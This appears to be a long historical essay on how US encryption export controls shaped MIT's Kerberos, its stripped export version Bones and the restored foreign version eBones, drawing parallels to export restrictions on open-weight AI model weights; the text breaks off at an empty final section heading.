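# Kerberos, Bones and eBones: what a 1990s export control on software implies for open-weight AI models

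## Kerberos, export controls and open-weight models: the background

Kerberos is a system that lets users and servers on a computer network prove their identities to each other. Programmers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built it in the 1980s. It depends on encryption, which United States law then put on the same export list as weapons. MIT therefore offered the rest of the world a copy with the encryption removed, called Bones. Programmers abroad put the encryption back to make eBones. The episode bears on a current dispute over whether a government can keep a downloadable AI model, or some of what the model can do, inside its borders.

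### One login, step by step

Kerberos came out of Project Athena, MIT's campus network of public workstations. Users had complete control of these machines. Steiner, Neuman and Schiller explain in *Kerberos* (1988) that a user could reboot a workstation or start it from their own tape, so a server had no reason to trust the username a workstation sent. In Bryant's *Designing an Authentication System* (1988), a dialogue about the design, one character says he will find out a colleague's username, make his workstation present it, and collect her mail.

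The remedy is a central server that holds a secret key for every user and every service. A fixed calculation turns a user's password into their key. The user and the mail server share no secret at the start, but each shares one with Kerberos, which can therefore help them confirm each other's identity. Kerberos encrypts with DES, the Data Encryption Standard, which the US government published in 1977. The same DES key both encrypts and decrypts, so a message that decrypts properly with a given key must have come from someone who held that key.

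A login, followed by a request for mail, runs like this:

1. The user types a username, and the workstation sends it to Kerberos. The password stays off the network.
2. Kerberos generates a random *session key*, a temporary key for this login, and puts it in a *ticket* together with the user's name, the workstation's address, the time and an expiry period. It encrypts the ticket with a key that only Kerberos and its own ticket-granting service hold. It then sends back the ticket and a second copy of the session key, and encrypts that whole reply with the user's key.
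3. The workstation asks for the password, turns it into a DES key and decrypts the reply. A wrong password produces gibberish.
4. To fetch mail, the workstation sends the ticket to the ticket-granting service along with an *authenticator*: the user's name, the address and the current time, encrypted with the session key. The service returns a ticket for the mail server and a new session key to go with it.
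5. The workstation sends the mail ticket and a fresh authenticator to the mail server. The server decrypts the ticket with its own key, finds the session key inside, uses that to decrypt the authenticator, and checks that the names, addresses and times agree.

Steiner, Neuman and Schiller write {x}K for "x encrypted with key K". In that notation, with c for the client, s for the server, K<sub>s</sub> for the server's own key and K<sub>s,c</sub> for the session key, the last step consists of two objects:

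- ticket = {s, c, address, timestamp, lifetime, K<sub>s,c</sub>}K<sub>s</sub>
- authenticator = {c, address, timestamp}K<sub>s,c</sub>

Only Kerberos and the mail server hold K<sub>s</sub>, so nobody else could have made the ticket. A thief who copies the ticket off the network cannot make a new authenticator without the session key, K<sub>s,c</sub>, which was sent to the user only in encrypted form. A copied authenticator expires within minutes. The user can also ask the server to prove its identity. The server then adds one to the timestamp, encrypts the result with the session key and sends it back. An impostor server cannot do this because it cannot decrypt the ticket to get the key.

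### Kerberos without encryption

Without DES, a ticket would be plain text that anyone could type. An impostor could put the same name in the ticket and the authenticator, and the mail server would find that the names match and hand over the mail. The session key would also cross the network unencrypted, so any eavesdropper could copy it.

The programs would still run, though. An application that uses Kerberos mostly calls two library routines, one that builds a request on the user's side and one that checks it on the server's side, and both can still return results without encryption. *Kerberos Users' Frequently Asked Questions* (Jaspan, 1995) describes Bones as a fake that supports software written for Kerberos "without providing any form of security whatsoever". Bones could not exchange messages with a real Kerberos server because it did not follow the real protocol.

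Such a copy provides no security, but it is quite useful as a starting point because it still has the database, the administrative tools and the ticket handling. Steiner and colleagues describe the encryption library as an independent module that a site could replace with another implementation of DES or a different encryption library. This design meant that a foreign programmer lacked only a small, clearly defined component, and a public standard specified what it had to compute.

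### Licences and the two control lists

An export licence is a government's permission to send a particular item abroad, usually to a named recipient and often with conditions on its use and resale. The United States had two licensing systems in the 1990s, and still does. The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover items on the US Munitions List. The Commerce Department administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), whose Commerce Control List covers "dual-use" items, those with both civilian and military applications.

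Encryption fell under the first of these systems because it hindered eavesdropping. The ITAR covered software "with the capability of maintaining secrecy or confidentiality of information", whoever the customer was. Drawing on conversations with senior officials, the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) concluded that the controls had two main purposes. One was to delay the spread of strong encryption, and so protect the government's ability to intercept and read foreign communications. Intelligence officials accepted that this ability would shrink in the long run whatever they did. The other purpose was to keep the government informed about the industry's products. Companies that needed a licence had to show the government what they were making, and the licensing process in turn influenced which products reached the world market.

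It mattered a good deal to an exporter which list an item was on. The main differences, as the committee set them out in 1996, were these:

| | Munitions List (State) | Commerce Control List (Commerce) |
|---|---|---|
| Basis for listing | Inherently military character, whatever the end use | Specific performance parameters |
| Prior approval of an export | Needed | Generally not needed |
| Time limit on a decision | None | 120 days |
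| Review by a judge | No | Yes |
| Equivalent product already available abroad | State may consider it | Commerce must consider it |

Kerberos did not clearly belong under either the State Department or the Commerce Department. Products that only check identity, control access or detect tampering went to Commerce automatically, and Kerberos was designed to check identity. But its library also let programmers encrypt whole messages, and it contained DES, which can encrypt any kind of data. According to Jaspan, the State Department had never formally defined the line between authentication and encryption. The form of the software also mattered. The National Research Council notes that when State released an encryption product to Commerce, it usually released only the compiled program. The source code, which did the same job but was easier to modify, generally stayed on the Munitions List.

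An exporter unsure which department had authority over a product could file a *commodity jurisdiction request*, formally asking the State Department which list governed it. The Department of State's *Amendments to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (1993) set criteria for the decision, a review period and a route of appeal. If the product fell under Commerce, the exporter still had to establish how Commerce's own rules classified it and whether they required a licence. Bones went through both stages and could then be exported to every destination without paperwork.

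At the end of 1996 the government moved all encryption not specifically designed for military use from the State Department's export control list to the Commerce Department's. The Department of State's *Amendment to the International Traffic In Arms Regulations* (1996) stated that the transfer did not "result in the decontrol of any of these items". Since then the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) have governed exports of civilian encryption software.

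### Publication, and files on a public server

Export controls generally do not cover material that is already publicly available. This principle, the *published exclusion*, exists partly because a licence requirement achieves little when any foreigner can find the text in a library. In the United States it also has a constitutional basis, since a ban on publishing raises First Amendment problems.

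The EAR's exclusion for published material is broad. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, the government's online text of the rule as of August 2026, unclassified software or technology falls outside the regulations once someone has made it available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Release through libraries, open conferences or public websites qualifies. The section makes two exceptions. Published encryption software stays controlled unless its source code meets further conditions. Files posted online also stay controlled if a machine tool or 3D printer can use them directly to make a firearm or its frame or receiver.

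The ITAR of the 1990s were stricter about software. They exempted "public domain information" without defining "information", and according to Jaspan, who warned that his summary was somewhat out of date, the State Department's position was that software did not count as information. On that view, a program that anyone could download for free from a public server could still be a controlled munition.

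To export something ordinarily means to send it abroad, but a person who puts a file on a public server does not send it anywhere. Someone in another country requests the file, and the server delivers it automatically. A control that covered only deliberate shipments would therefore miss software downloaded from the internet. The EAR close this gap for controlled encryption software. *§ 734.17 Export of encryption source code and object code software*, a rule of the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), defines export to include making such software available for transfer on a site that people outside the country can reach, unless whoever posts it takes adequate precautions. For some products, those precautions include an automatic check of the requester's internet address, a notice that export rules apply, and an acknowledgement from the recipient.

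Posting most software openly takes it outside the EAR, but posting controlled encryption software can itself be an export that needs permission. A government that wants to restrict a new kind of file has to decide which rule will apply to it.

### What an AI model consists of

The files now in dispute are *model weights*, the numbers learned in training that determine what an AI model does. A language model turns text into numbers, then uses a long series of multiplications and additions to predict what comes next. The weights are the multipliers, and there are often many billions of them. Training starts with weights that produce nonsense and adjusts them slightly, over and over, on an enormous quantity of text until the predictions are good. This takes large numbers of specialised chips. Running the finished model takes far fewer, and the program that does the arithmetic is small compared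 with the weights. The weights file has no equivalent of the DES library in Kerberos, a labelled component that holds one ability and that an engineer could simply remove.

Anyone can download and run an *open-weight model*, whereas the developer of a *closed model* keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) lists what people can do when they have the weights: archive a model, test it independently, run it on their own machines or through another provider, and adapt it. Open-weight models are not fully open source, since developers often withhold the training data and code needed to recreate them from scratch.

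Open-weight models are now widely used, and many of the popular ones come from outside the United States. Dunivin searched about 21 million scientific articles for papers that used language models in their research. Among those from the first half of 2026 that relied on a single family of models, 44.0% used an open-weight one, and Chinese families made up 60.5% of that open-weight use. An American export control would therefore cover only part of the supply, at least for this group of users.

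People can change or imitate a model in two main ways without repeating its original training. *Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples, at a small fraction of the original cost. It alters the weights, so it requires either a copy of them or a provider that offers fine-tuning as a service. In *distillation*, an engineer puts many questions to a stronger model, collects its answers and trains a second model on them to answer similarly. Access to a hosted service can be enough for this, without a copy of the original weights.

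Distillation resembles an older software method called *clean-room reimplementation*, in which one group studies a program and describes what it does, and a second group, which has never seen the code, writes a new program from that description. Companies have used this method to avoid copyright claims. It matters for export control because only the description has to cross a border. Writing DES abroad from the published standard is similar. With distillation, however, nobody has a full description of what the large model does, so the copy learns from examples and matches the original only as far as those examples and its capacity allow.

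A *safeguard* is a measure meant to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks, such as building a weapon. Developers build some safeguards into the weights, for instance by training the model to refuse certain requests or by keeping dangerous material out of its training data. They add others to a hosted service, such as filters on questions and answers, checks on who the customer is, and staff who watch for abuse and close accounts. When a developer releases the weights, the model still has its refusal training, but people who download it can fine-tune it. The download doesn't include the hosted service's safeguards, and whoever runs the copy decides whether to replace them.

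### The question

A government worried about where AI models end up could forbid the release of a weights file or allow only a reduced version, with some abilities missing or refusals trained in, much as MIT released Bones. Could people abroad then restore or replace what was withheld? To restore it, they would modify the version they have, as the makers of eBones did, and the nearest equivalent for a model is fine-tuning. To replace it, they would need to train their own model, with or without distillation, which may take very different resources from writing a DES library.

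## How MIT stripped Kerberos for export and an Australian programmer restored it

MIT at first meant to keep back only the encryption library. The project's leader announced in Steiner's *Kerberos documentation*, a notice from April 1988, that the rest of the code would enter the public domain after a test release. Under that plan, a programmer abroad would have received the code with its calls to the DES encryption and decryption routines intact, and would have had to supply only the library. Bones, the version that foreign customers could order by 1990, lacked both the library and the calls to it.

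### Making Bones

A program did most of the cutting. Jaspan (1992), in *RELEASED*, the first draft of the Kerberos FAQ, described two steps:

1. MIT's programmers marked every call to a DES function in the Kerberos source code with a conditional instruction, `#ifdef NOENCRYPTION`, and supplied substitute code that did without encryption. Anyone who compiled the source with NOENCRYPTION switched on got a system that needed no DES library.
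2. A program called "piranha" went through the marked source, deleted the calls and kept the substitutes. The result was Bones.

John Kohl, a Kerberos developer, did this work. In Kohl (1999), *Re: src/domestic*, a message to a mailing list for the NetBSD operating system, he wrote that the team removed every call "to be absolutely sure we got the 'right' answer" from the State Department. The right answer was that the ITAR did not cover Bones. Company lawyers filed the commodity jurisdiction request. Kohl added that he had no direct experience of what would have happened if the team had left the calls in.

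Exporters generally assumed that the department would have ruled against a program with ready-made places for encryption, because it was nearly a finished encryption product and the user could add a library from any country. In Weinstein (1996), *Re: Crippled Notes export encryption*, Jeff Weinstein of the browser company Netscape described the common view that the ITAR applied to software with "pluggable" encryption just as they did to software that contained encryption. Another participant, who signed as derek, pointed out that Bones could not easily be called pluggable, because MIT had removed the encryption calls too. Neither cited a ruling, so their messages are good evidence of what exporters believed but weaker evidence of what the department would have decided.

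MIT might have tried removing less of Kerberos. In August 1989 the State Department was handing the Commerce Department control over exports of any product that used encryption only to authenticate users or protect passwords. The programmer John Gilmore took down the new categories over the telephone and published them in *US export control of cryptography is changing* (1989). He had also talked informally with an official at the National Security Agency (NSA), the intelligence agency that reviewed encryption exports. He got the impression that the NSA would judge a program by what it did as shipped, and would accept the risk that someone abroad might modify the source code.

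Kerberos as shipped did not qualify, however, because its library could also encrypt whole messages. Removing the routines for that would not have been enough, because anyone with the source code could use the subroutine that encrypts tickets to encrypt messages just as well.

Mensch (1990), in *Project Athena software now available on tape!*, offered MIT's software for $300 in North America and $400 elsewhere. Any tape sent outside the United States would contain Bones, which could not be used for authentication as supplied. MIT openly told customers "you will have to add the DES calls".

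The full version, meanwhile, was on a public server in Massachusetts, where anyone could download it by anonymous FTP, then the usual way to copy files from a distant computer without an account. Rochlis (1990), in *Re: availability of kerberos*, explained that MIT held whoever downloaded the code responsible for any export problem. A README file on the server named a contact for the version without encryption. The only safeguard against foreign downloads was a written warning, which some people ignored. Bolton (1995), in *Re: Kerberos availability*, reported seeing the full version running in Australia. Foreigners could therefore get encryption without eBones, but eBones let them get it without an illegal export.

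It is a little unclear who produced Bones. Davies (1994), in *Re: Kerberos 5, bones version?*, repeated a remark from a trade show that Digital Equipment Corporation, a large computer maker, had produced it, not MIT. Kohl used an MIT address in 1990 but signed at least one message around that time as a Digital employee. That would explain the rumour and his mention of company lawyers.

### Putting the encryption back

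Eric Young was a system programmer at Bond University in Queensland. His department was about to buy Digital workstations, and he had been finding out how to make a computer's network card read all the traffic on its segment of cable. Young remarked that this "puts one off" having student labs on the same segment as servers, in a message that Kohl passed on to MIT's developers (Kohl 1990, *Eric the Young: Bones at bu*). This led him to resume his earlier work on Bones.

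He released the DES library first. Bond was not on the internet, so Richard Oxbrow at the University of Melbourne put the file on a server there, with a notice titled "giving the body back to bones.tar.Z". The notice did not reach everyone on the Kerberos mailing list, so Dan Kolkowitz at Stanford reposted it (Kolkowitz (1990), *reposting of a message*).

Kohl compared the library with MIT's. DES was a public standard, but Kerberos also relied on supporting routines that MIT had written in a nonstandard way. The routine `string_to_key` turns a password into a DES key. If two sites calculate it differently, the same password produces different keys and the login fails. Oxbrow had warned that Young's version probably differed from MIT's. Kohl replied that "surprisingly" it used "the same twisted algorithm". His reply also survives in a repost, Kolkowitz (1990), *reposting of second message*.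 The checksum routine `quad_cksum` did not match, because MIT was distributing a broken version and Young had not reproduced the fault. The two versions of that routine would therefore not work together.

Kohl also asked whether anyone at Bond was preparing changes that would put the calls back into Bones. Young's message of 29 August 1990 looks like the answer. He had a working version with DES and only the encrypted forms of remote login (`rlogin -x`) and remote file copying (`rcp -x`) left to finish. Kohl had taken the calls out himself but was evidently quite happy to see them restored, and he forwarded the message to his colleagues as news on "the 'rest' of converting Bones to Kerberos".

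Young finished on 12 September. Bond's connection to the internet discussion groups had failed again, so he emailed his announcement to Oxbrow, who posted it the next day as Oxbrow (1990), *KB kerberos (export Bones.tar.Z)*. Apart from a README and a page of comments, the release consisted of three compressed files:

| File | Size in bytes | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| eBones-p9.patch.Z | 16,383 | Changes to Bones that restore the calls to DES |
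| eBones-p9-des.tar.Z | 32,990 | Young's DES library |
| eBones-p9.tar.Z | 665,774 | Bones with the changes made and the library installed |

A *patch* is a list of line-by-line changes that a standard tool can apply. Someone who already had Bones needed only the two small files, while everyone else could compile the large one.

Young called this his finished version, then listed what was still wrong with it:

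- The DES routines needed to be compatible with MIT's and were not yet.
- Encrypted remote login and file copying might fail when the machine at the other end ran MIT's version.
- He had tested less than he wanted to, because other work was about to bury him. Everything ran on Digital's VAX computers, but he had not been able to try three other common processor types (68000, SPARC and MIPS).

A university could still run eBones among its own VAX machines, because every computer would have the same routines. The incompatibilities mattered to anyone who wanted to connect with an American site, as Young did. He later said that Kerberos made it possible to log in to MIT from Australia, provided that his DES routines gave exactly the same results as MIT's.

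He therefore needed an American copy to check against, and expected to get one legally because Digital was about to ship MIT's DES library in compiled form with version 4 of Ultrix, its Unix operating system. Young planned to make his routines "100% compatible" with the library, "by brute force if needed".

### Digital's exportable Kerberos

Young installed Ultrix 4.0 and listed the contents of its DES library, which had routines for preparing keys, turning passwords into keys and calculating checksums, but none for encrypting data. Digital had also disabled the section of the manual page that described the encryption functions. In Young (1990), *So much for kerberos in Ultrix 4.0 (outside the USA)*, posted on 5 October, he called the package "a total waste of time" and suggested that Digital had misled its customers. He had noticed that finished programs such as the Kerberos server contained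 DES, but he could not call it from his own software.

Several people who knew the rules replied under the same title. Jerome Saltzer of MIT thought Digital had gone exactly as far as the law allowed. Saltzer (1990) explained that the current interpretation permitted encryption in an authentication system only if users could not easily get at it for general purposes. He also listed the distribution methods people had been discussing: no encryption, a lightweight substitute for DES, hooks for the user's own encryption, and real DES. Steven Miller of Digital wrote that the NSA had to approve any export that used cryptography, and that it had recently begun to allow embedded cryptography for authentication alone (Miller, 1990).

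The fullest account came from Bill Brown, the Digital engineer who had altered the libraries (Brown, 1990). He had removed every function that let users encrypt text of their own choosing, including the pair that Kerberos applications use to exchange private messages. The libraries still used DES on the data needed to prove an identity, so a program built with them would follow the same protocol as one built with MIT's and could log in to a server at MIT. Brown believed no other company shipped as much. The export rule also limited what Americans could buy from Digital, because the company had no internal means of shipping them a different kit and sent them the same restricted libraries.

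Digital could export working DES and MIT could not, largely because Digital shipped compiled programs and MIT distributed source code. A company can hide an encryption routine inside a compiled program so that few customers will be able to reuse it, whereas source code shows every routine.

Young had apologised before Brown's reply went out. In a second message, *Re: So much for kerberos in Ultrix 4.0* (Young, 1990), he wrote that he had been harsh on Digital and that his frustration was really with the US export controls. He had taken "binary" to mean a compiled library that he could link to his own programs, whereas Digital meant finished programs whose built-in encryption other programs could not use. The rules annoyed him all the more because several DES libraries already existed outside the United States and anyone abroad could copy the full Kerberos over the network. He had written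 his own DES, but still could not call it a replacement for MIT's until he had tested it against a working American version.

Young may have been better off than he thought. If the Ultrix libraries followed MIT's protocol, as Brown said, a small program built with them could have served as the American end of a test. It isn't clear whether Young tried this. The stripped DES library also contained a compiled copy of MIT's checksum routine, which Kohl had found to be incompatible. On the day of Young's complaint, Oxbrow (1990) posted a new README for eBones in *eBones/kerberos (non USA) at patch level 9*. Young had written in the README that he would correct the checksum once he had Ultrix 4, and it now included a note that the checksum was the same as MIT's. Nobody explained how he did it, but the timing suggests that the export version of Ultrix supplied the missing detail.

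An undated copy of the *eBones p9.README* that appears to be later lists a second type of computer that eBones had been tested on, the DECstation 3100, which had a MIPS processor. Encrypted remote login worked between the DECstation and a VAX.

### How much Young had to add

The file sizes in the September announcement allow a rough calculation of Young's share of eBones:

(16,383 + 32,990) / 665,774 = 49,373 / 665,774 ≈ 7.4%

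The patch accounts for about 2.5 percentage points and the DES library for about 5. Nearly everything else was MIT's work, which the United States had allowed out of the country.

Both inputs are approximate. Compression shrinks some files more than others, so the proportions in the uncompressed code may differ. A patch also usually repeats some of the original lines to show where each change belongs, so Young probably wrote less new code than the size of the patch suggests.

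The percentage measures how much text was missing, which is a poor guide to how hard it was to write. Young had to find each place where Kerberos should encrypt or decrypt something and supply the right key and data. He also had to match MIT's peculiarities without seeing MIT's code for them. In the 1996 discussion of pluggable encryption, Derek remembered that it "took a lot of work for someone down under" to replace the calls. No record shows how many hours Young spent. He had a working version by late August 1990, but he had begun the project earlier and put it aside, so the few weeks visible in his messages are a minimum.

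The debugging went on much longer, and Young (1992) was still correcting the DES library in May of that year, after a user in France had trouble installing and running Kerberos with it. Software engineers still regarded DES as an obstacle in 1994, when Mark Gooderum was working on Kerberos for NetBSD. He did not plan to build a version for foreigners and considered a DES library "non-trivial" to write from scratch. In reply, zuhn (1994), *Re: Kerberos*, told him that a compatible library was already available on servers outside the United States, so programmers after the first could download one instead of writing their own.

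### Was eBones a clean-room copy?

The term "clean-room" fits Young's work badly, because clean-room programmers never see the original code. Young worked directly in MIT's code, from which the encryption had been removed. Oxbrow (1991), *Re: kerberos export version / refilled*, accurately describes the product as MIT's Bones with the encryption calls restored and a DES library from outside the United States.

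Young would have found a clean-room copy much harder to make. According to O'Reilly's *Kerberos 4*, an extract from a handbook on the system, the details of the protocol were documented through MIT's published source code. A team that avoided the source would have had to work out many of those details from papers, manuals and the behaviour of running systems. Young also had no copyright reason to avoid the source, because MIT's licence let anyone copy, change and redistribute it free of charge, as long as they kept the copyright notice and obeyed the export rules.

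The DES library comes closer to a clean-room implementation. Young wrote it outside the United States and designed it to fit MIT's manual page for the equivalent routines. But he had no separate team to study the original and describe it to him, and he planned to adjust his routines against a compiled copy of MIT's. Even the library is therefore better described as "independently written" than as "clean-room".

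Export law depended on where the encryption came from, so it did not require a clean room. Bones had left the United States without any encryption, and Young's DES had never been there, so O'Reilly's handbook could describe eBones as free of the American controls. The episode is strong evidence that outsiders could restore a missing part to a program they otherwise had in full, but much weaker evidence that they could have rebuilt Kerberos without any of MIT's code.

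### John Gilmore's request

Jaspan had written in 1992 that there was "absolutely no question" about the legality of sending Bones abroad. Gilmore wanted the government to confirm this in writing. By 1994 he was at Cygnus Support, a software company that shipped its products worldwide, and on 13 January he filed a commodity jurisdiction request for Bones with the State Department. The department gave it case number 012-94 and had 15 working days to answer.

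Gilmore published his request as *Export request (CJR) filed for Kerberos Bones* (1994). He argued that Bones belonged under the Commerce Department's jurisdiction because it was publicly available and contained "no encryption routines or hooks for encryption". The form was meant for munitions, so he also confirmed that the software had no ballistic protection or infrared signature reduction. He sent a copy to the NSA and pointed out that the agency could download the full source code. He enclosed MIT's README on how it had prepared the software for export but left it out of the published text, so Jaspan's FAQ and Kohl's message are the best available descriptions of how MIT stripped the software.

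The State Department ruled on 1 February, after 19 days. Gilmore (1994), *Commodity Jurisdiction success for Kerberos Bones!*, reproduces the letter. After consulting the Commerce and Defense Departments, the State Department had determined that Bones fell under Commerce's jurisdiction. It gave no reasons in the letter and told Gilmore to ask Commerce about its requirements before exporting anything. Gilmore (1994), *Re: International ftp of Kerberos "bones"*, reports that by May Bones had formal export permission and was back in MIT's public archive.

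Gilmore's request named "patchlevel 6", whereas Young had built eBones on patchlevel 9. The patchlevel is the number of rounds of MIT's corrections that a copy of the program includes. The file Gilmore submitted came from a directory labelled 900104, which appears to mean 4 January 1990. MIT's operating manual of the same date, Kohl (1990), *operation.mss*, already covered patches through level 7, so the Bones file was probably slightly out of date even then. Young told Kohl in August 1990 that he had applied the Bones patches up to level 9. The State Department therefore ruled in 1994 on an older version than the one to which Young had restored encryption more than three years before.

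Some people thought the exercise was pointless. Bede McCall of the MITRE Corporation, a research contractor, objected that Bones had been available for unrestricted export for several years (McCall 1994, *RE: Kerberos-5 worldwide*). He knew of no export restriction on software without cryptography, and felt that asking for permission caused confusion by implying that people needed it.

Gilmore agreed that the law did not require him to ask. But in Gilmore (1994), *Re: Kerberos-5 worldwide*, he noted that mistakes could carry ten years in prison, and that Bones was a special case because it derived from software under embargo. Though everyone knew what MIT had intended, he wanted proof that the government accepted the result, in case he had to show it to a judge. He also thought that uncertainty suited the NSA, because cautious people would not export things that the law allowed.

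McCall was right about the outcome, and Kohl's later account supports him, since lawyers had put the question to the State Department when Kohl made Bones. Gilmore believed that Digital had filed at least one request about Kerberos. But the department did not publish its guidelines, and an answer to one company's lawyers was of little use to an exporter who had never seen it. Gilmore removed the doubt about what the government had accepted, but only for Bones. In May 1994 he wrote that more capable versions of Kerberos might be exportable, since the system offered authentication rather than secrecy, but that nobody had tested this legally.

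## How foreign versions of Kerberos spread and the US rules were relaxed

People abroad had been running eBones for more than three years by the time the State Department confirmed, in February 1994, that Bones could be exported. Few of them wanted Bones itself. In 1995 a user in Mexico told the Kerberos mailing list that his centre knew about Bones but wanted the complete system. One reply agreed that Bones would not help him, because it provided no security. Smørgrav (1995), writing from Norway in *Re: Exporting Kerberos*, recommended eBones instead. He had used it and said that it "seems to work very well" and that many FTP servers carried it.

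### From eBones to KTH-KRB

Some users needed the restored calls to the cipher more than the cipher itself. In October 1991 Claude Lecommandeur, at the Swiss university EPFL, already had a DES library and wanted documentation showing where Kerberos should call it. Oxbrow (1991), in *Re: kerberos outside US*, referred him to the Melbourne server that held eBones but was not sure how it compared with "the real thing". Young's installation note for his DES library lists a second copy of eBones on a server in Finland. According to the note, users should put the newer library into the eBones source and then compile Kerberos as usual.

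Programmers at KTH, the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, developed eBones much further. In the README for their version, KTH-KRB, they described it as a heavily altered copy of Young's patchlevel 9 release. They had installed a later version of his DES library, rewritten most of the source in standard C, and added support for one-time passwords and for AFS, a file system shared across a network. KTH's *Kerberos page* lists eleven families of operating system on which the software was known to work, whereas Young had managed to test his on two types of computer. The page also offers programs that encrypt graphical sessions and network tunnels.

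KTH-KRB kept the design of MIT's Kerberos 4, including its faults. In March 2003 KTH warned that a flaw in the protocol affected every version of the Kerberos 4 server, and advised users to move to Kerberos 5.

### FreeBSD's two copies

FreeBSD, a free operating system related to Unix, also included eBones, but its developers had to maintain two copies. American law restricted the export of encryption software from the United States even if a foreigner had written it. People could therefore bring Young's code into the country freely, but they could not export it from an American server without a licence. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Kerberos*, a page of instructions for building Kerberos 4 from FreeBSD's eBones, warns readers not to distribute Kerberos abroad without a munitions licence.

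Mark Murray, a FreeBSD developer in Cape Town, set up a foreign copy. *DES, eBones and crypt availble for non-US!* (Murray, 1995) explained how he kept it legal. The DES package came from South Africa and Australia and had never been in the United States. The eBones package was harder because the American team kept changing its copy. Murray matched each change using code legally available elsewhere, until the two versions differed only in comments and spacing. The compiled programs should have been practically identical, but only Murray's could be distributed freely across borders.

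By March 1996 a server in Pretoria held the full history of this code, so there was "no need to break US law" to get it, as Murray (1996) wrote in *REMINDER*. The connection was slow, and he advised people to receive the changes by email. In its FAQ, the FreeBSD project gave further addresses in Brazil and Finland for the DES package. The project also asked foreigners not to download encryption from American servers, because that could get their operators into serious legal trouble.

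The supply of foreign versions also depended on the law in the countries that hosted them. In 1994 an internet user warned that exporting encryption from Australia was also illegal. Young (1994), in *Re: SUMMARY: crypt(1) outside the USA*, replied that he knew of no such restriction on his library and that nobody had come after him yet.

### Leaked American copies

Foreigners could also get MIT's own code from servers outside the United States. Bolton's 1995 claim about a full copy in Australia was a recollection on a mailing list, and he gave no details that anyone could check. Later reports were more specific. Lee (1997), in *Re: MIT Kerberos V5 R1.0.2 is released*, named a public server outside the United States where he had seen the source of Kerberos 5. Eisler (1999), in *Re: DES module in kernel?*, gave the address of a server at Oxford University. Eisler, an engineer at Sun Microsystems,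 wrote that the files there were identical to MIT's and that someone was regularly exporting them, "apparently illegally".

Leaked copies could fall behind MIT's releases. When Lee wrote, MIT had reached release 1.0.2, but the foreign server he knew of had only 1.0. The people who ran FreeBSD's foreign servers also needed code whose origin they could defend, which a leaked copy was not.

### Heimdal and the public specification

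Kerberos 5, unlike its predecessor, had a full written specification, RFC 1510, which John Kohl and Clifford Neuman published in 1993. A foreign programmer could work from that document without needing a stripped copy of the program.

Two programmers in Sweden wrote a version of Kerberos called Heimdal. It was on KTH's website by November 1997, and they presented it at an American computing conference in 1998 (Danielsson and Westerlund 1998, *Heimdal*). In November 1997, Mokrejs (1997), in *Re: MIT Kerberos V5 R1.0.2 is released*, answered a question about getting MIT's release to Europe by suggesting KTH-KRB or Heimdal. He quoted Heimdal's list of goals, the first of which was an implementation that people could use freely outside the United States. In KTH's manual, *Heimdal*, the first goal became free use "by anyone".

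The manual's other goals put compatibility with software already in use, most of all MIT's, ahead of the RFC 1510 specification. Heimdal was to follow the same protocol as existing implementations, and to follow RFC 1510 where it did not conflict with those implementations. It was also to be reasonably compatible with MIT's programming interface, so that applications written for one could use the other.

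Heimdal's core was probably new code. KTH openly traced KTH-KRB to eBones and MIT, but described Heimdal only as an implementation of Kerberos 5 and named no earlier program as its source. Heimdal was not a clean-room project, though, because Johan Danielsson, one of its two authors, also signed KTH's page for the Kerberos 4 software and so knew a descendant of MIT's older code well. It would take a file-by-file comparison to show whether any of that code ended up in Heimdal.

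Microsoft also wrote its own Kerberos 5 for Windows 2000, and *Heimdal and Windows 2000 Kerberos* (Westerlund and Danielsson, 2001) explained how to make it work with Heimdal. Two teams outside MIT had produced working versions, which is good evidence that outsiders could rebuild Kerberos 5 without reusing MIT's program. Rebuilding Kerberos 5 may have taken longer than restoring Kerberos 4. About four years passed between RFC 1510 and the first signs of Heimdal, compared with roughly eight months between the January 1990 Bones file and eBones. The comparison is loose, because it isn't clear when the Swedish developers started, and KTH-KRB and the leaked copies made their work less urgent.

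Some potential users had not heard of the foreign versions of Kerberos. In January 2000, a reader asked in Slashdot's *Kerberos Outside the US?* whether there was really no working system like Kerberos 5 outside the United States.

### From Young's DES library to OpenSSL

Young's DES library outlasted eBones. In April 1995 he was looking for a "mindless programming project", and his friend Tim Hudson suggested SSL, the protocol browsers used to encrypt connections to websites. Hudson pointed out that SSL contained DES, which Young had already written, and said he wanted to use SSL for remote login. Young's account in *SSLeay* (1995) does not mention export rules. The job was far larger than he expected, because SSL also needed public-key encryption, which he knew nothing about, as well as arithmetic on very large numbers and software to manage certificates. He treated it as a learning exercise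 and wrote the whole library himself.

SSLeay, named after Young's initials, became OpenSSL in December 1998, when he and Hudson were leaving for the American security company RSA. The new project started from two public versions of SSLeay and an unreleased third (OpenSSL, 2018). Young's note on how to use his DES library with eBones was still in the source code of a much later release, OpenSSL 1.0.1i. He had added a remark above it in 1995 saying that he no longer knew if the note was true.

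The export rules were the main reason Young wrote his DES library, which he needed to complete Bones. By his own account, they had little to do with his later decision to start SSLeay, except that he already had a DES library to put into it.

US export controls did a lot for SSLeay's popularity abroad. American companies could export browsers and web servers only with 40-bit keys, which were short enough to break, while Young could offer full-strength encryption to anyone. McLellan (1999), in *RSA Down Under*, attributed much of the demand to foreign programmers knowing that American companies were selling them deliberately weakened products. McLellan was a consultant to RSA's parent company, which had just hired Young and was selling a toolkit like SSLeay, so he had a reason to tell the story this way. However, OpenSSL's own history supports his account of the weak exports. SSLeay was also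 attractive because it was free, its licence was liberal, and the patent on RSA's public-key method applied only in the United States. Even without export controls, someone would probably have written a free SSL library, but it would have had stronger American competition.

In 1998 Young and Hudson repeated the Bones episode with a bigger program. Netscape published the source code of its browser, Mozilla, with the encryption removed. By McLellan's account, a team led by the two Australians put full-strength SSL back "overnight" and called the result Cryptozilla. "Overnight" may be an exaggeration, but they could reuse a finished library, which Young had lacked in 1990.

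Young found it harder to prove where code came from than to write it. The Commerce Department would not interfere with RSA's Australian toolkit only if no American technology or personnel had gone into it. He therefore rewrote every part of SSLeay whose foreign origin he could not document. For the cipher RC4, he worked from published conference proceedings, and RSA's engineers then had to produce the original code to show that his version was different. McLellan reports that officials in both countries eventually certified the toolkit as entirely Australian.

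### The 1996 transfer

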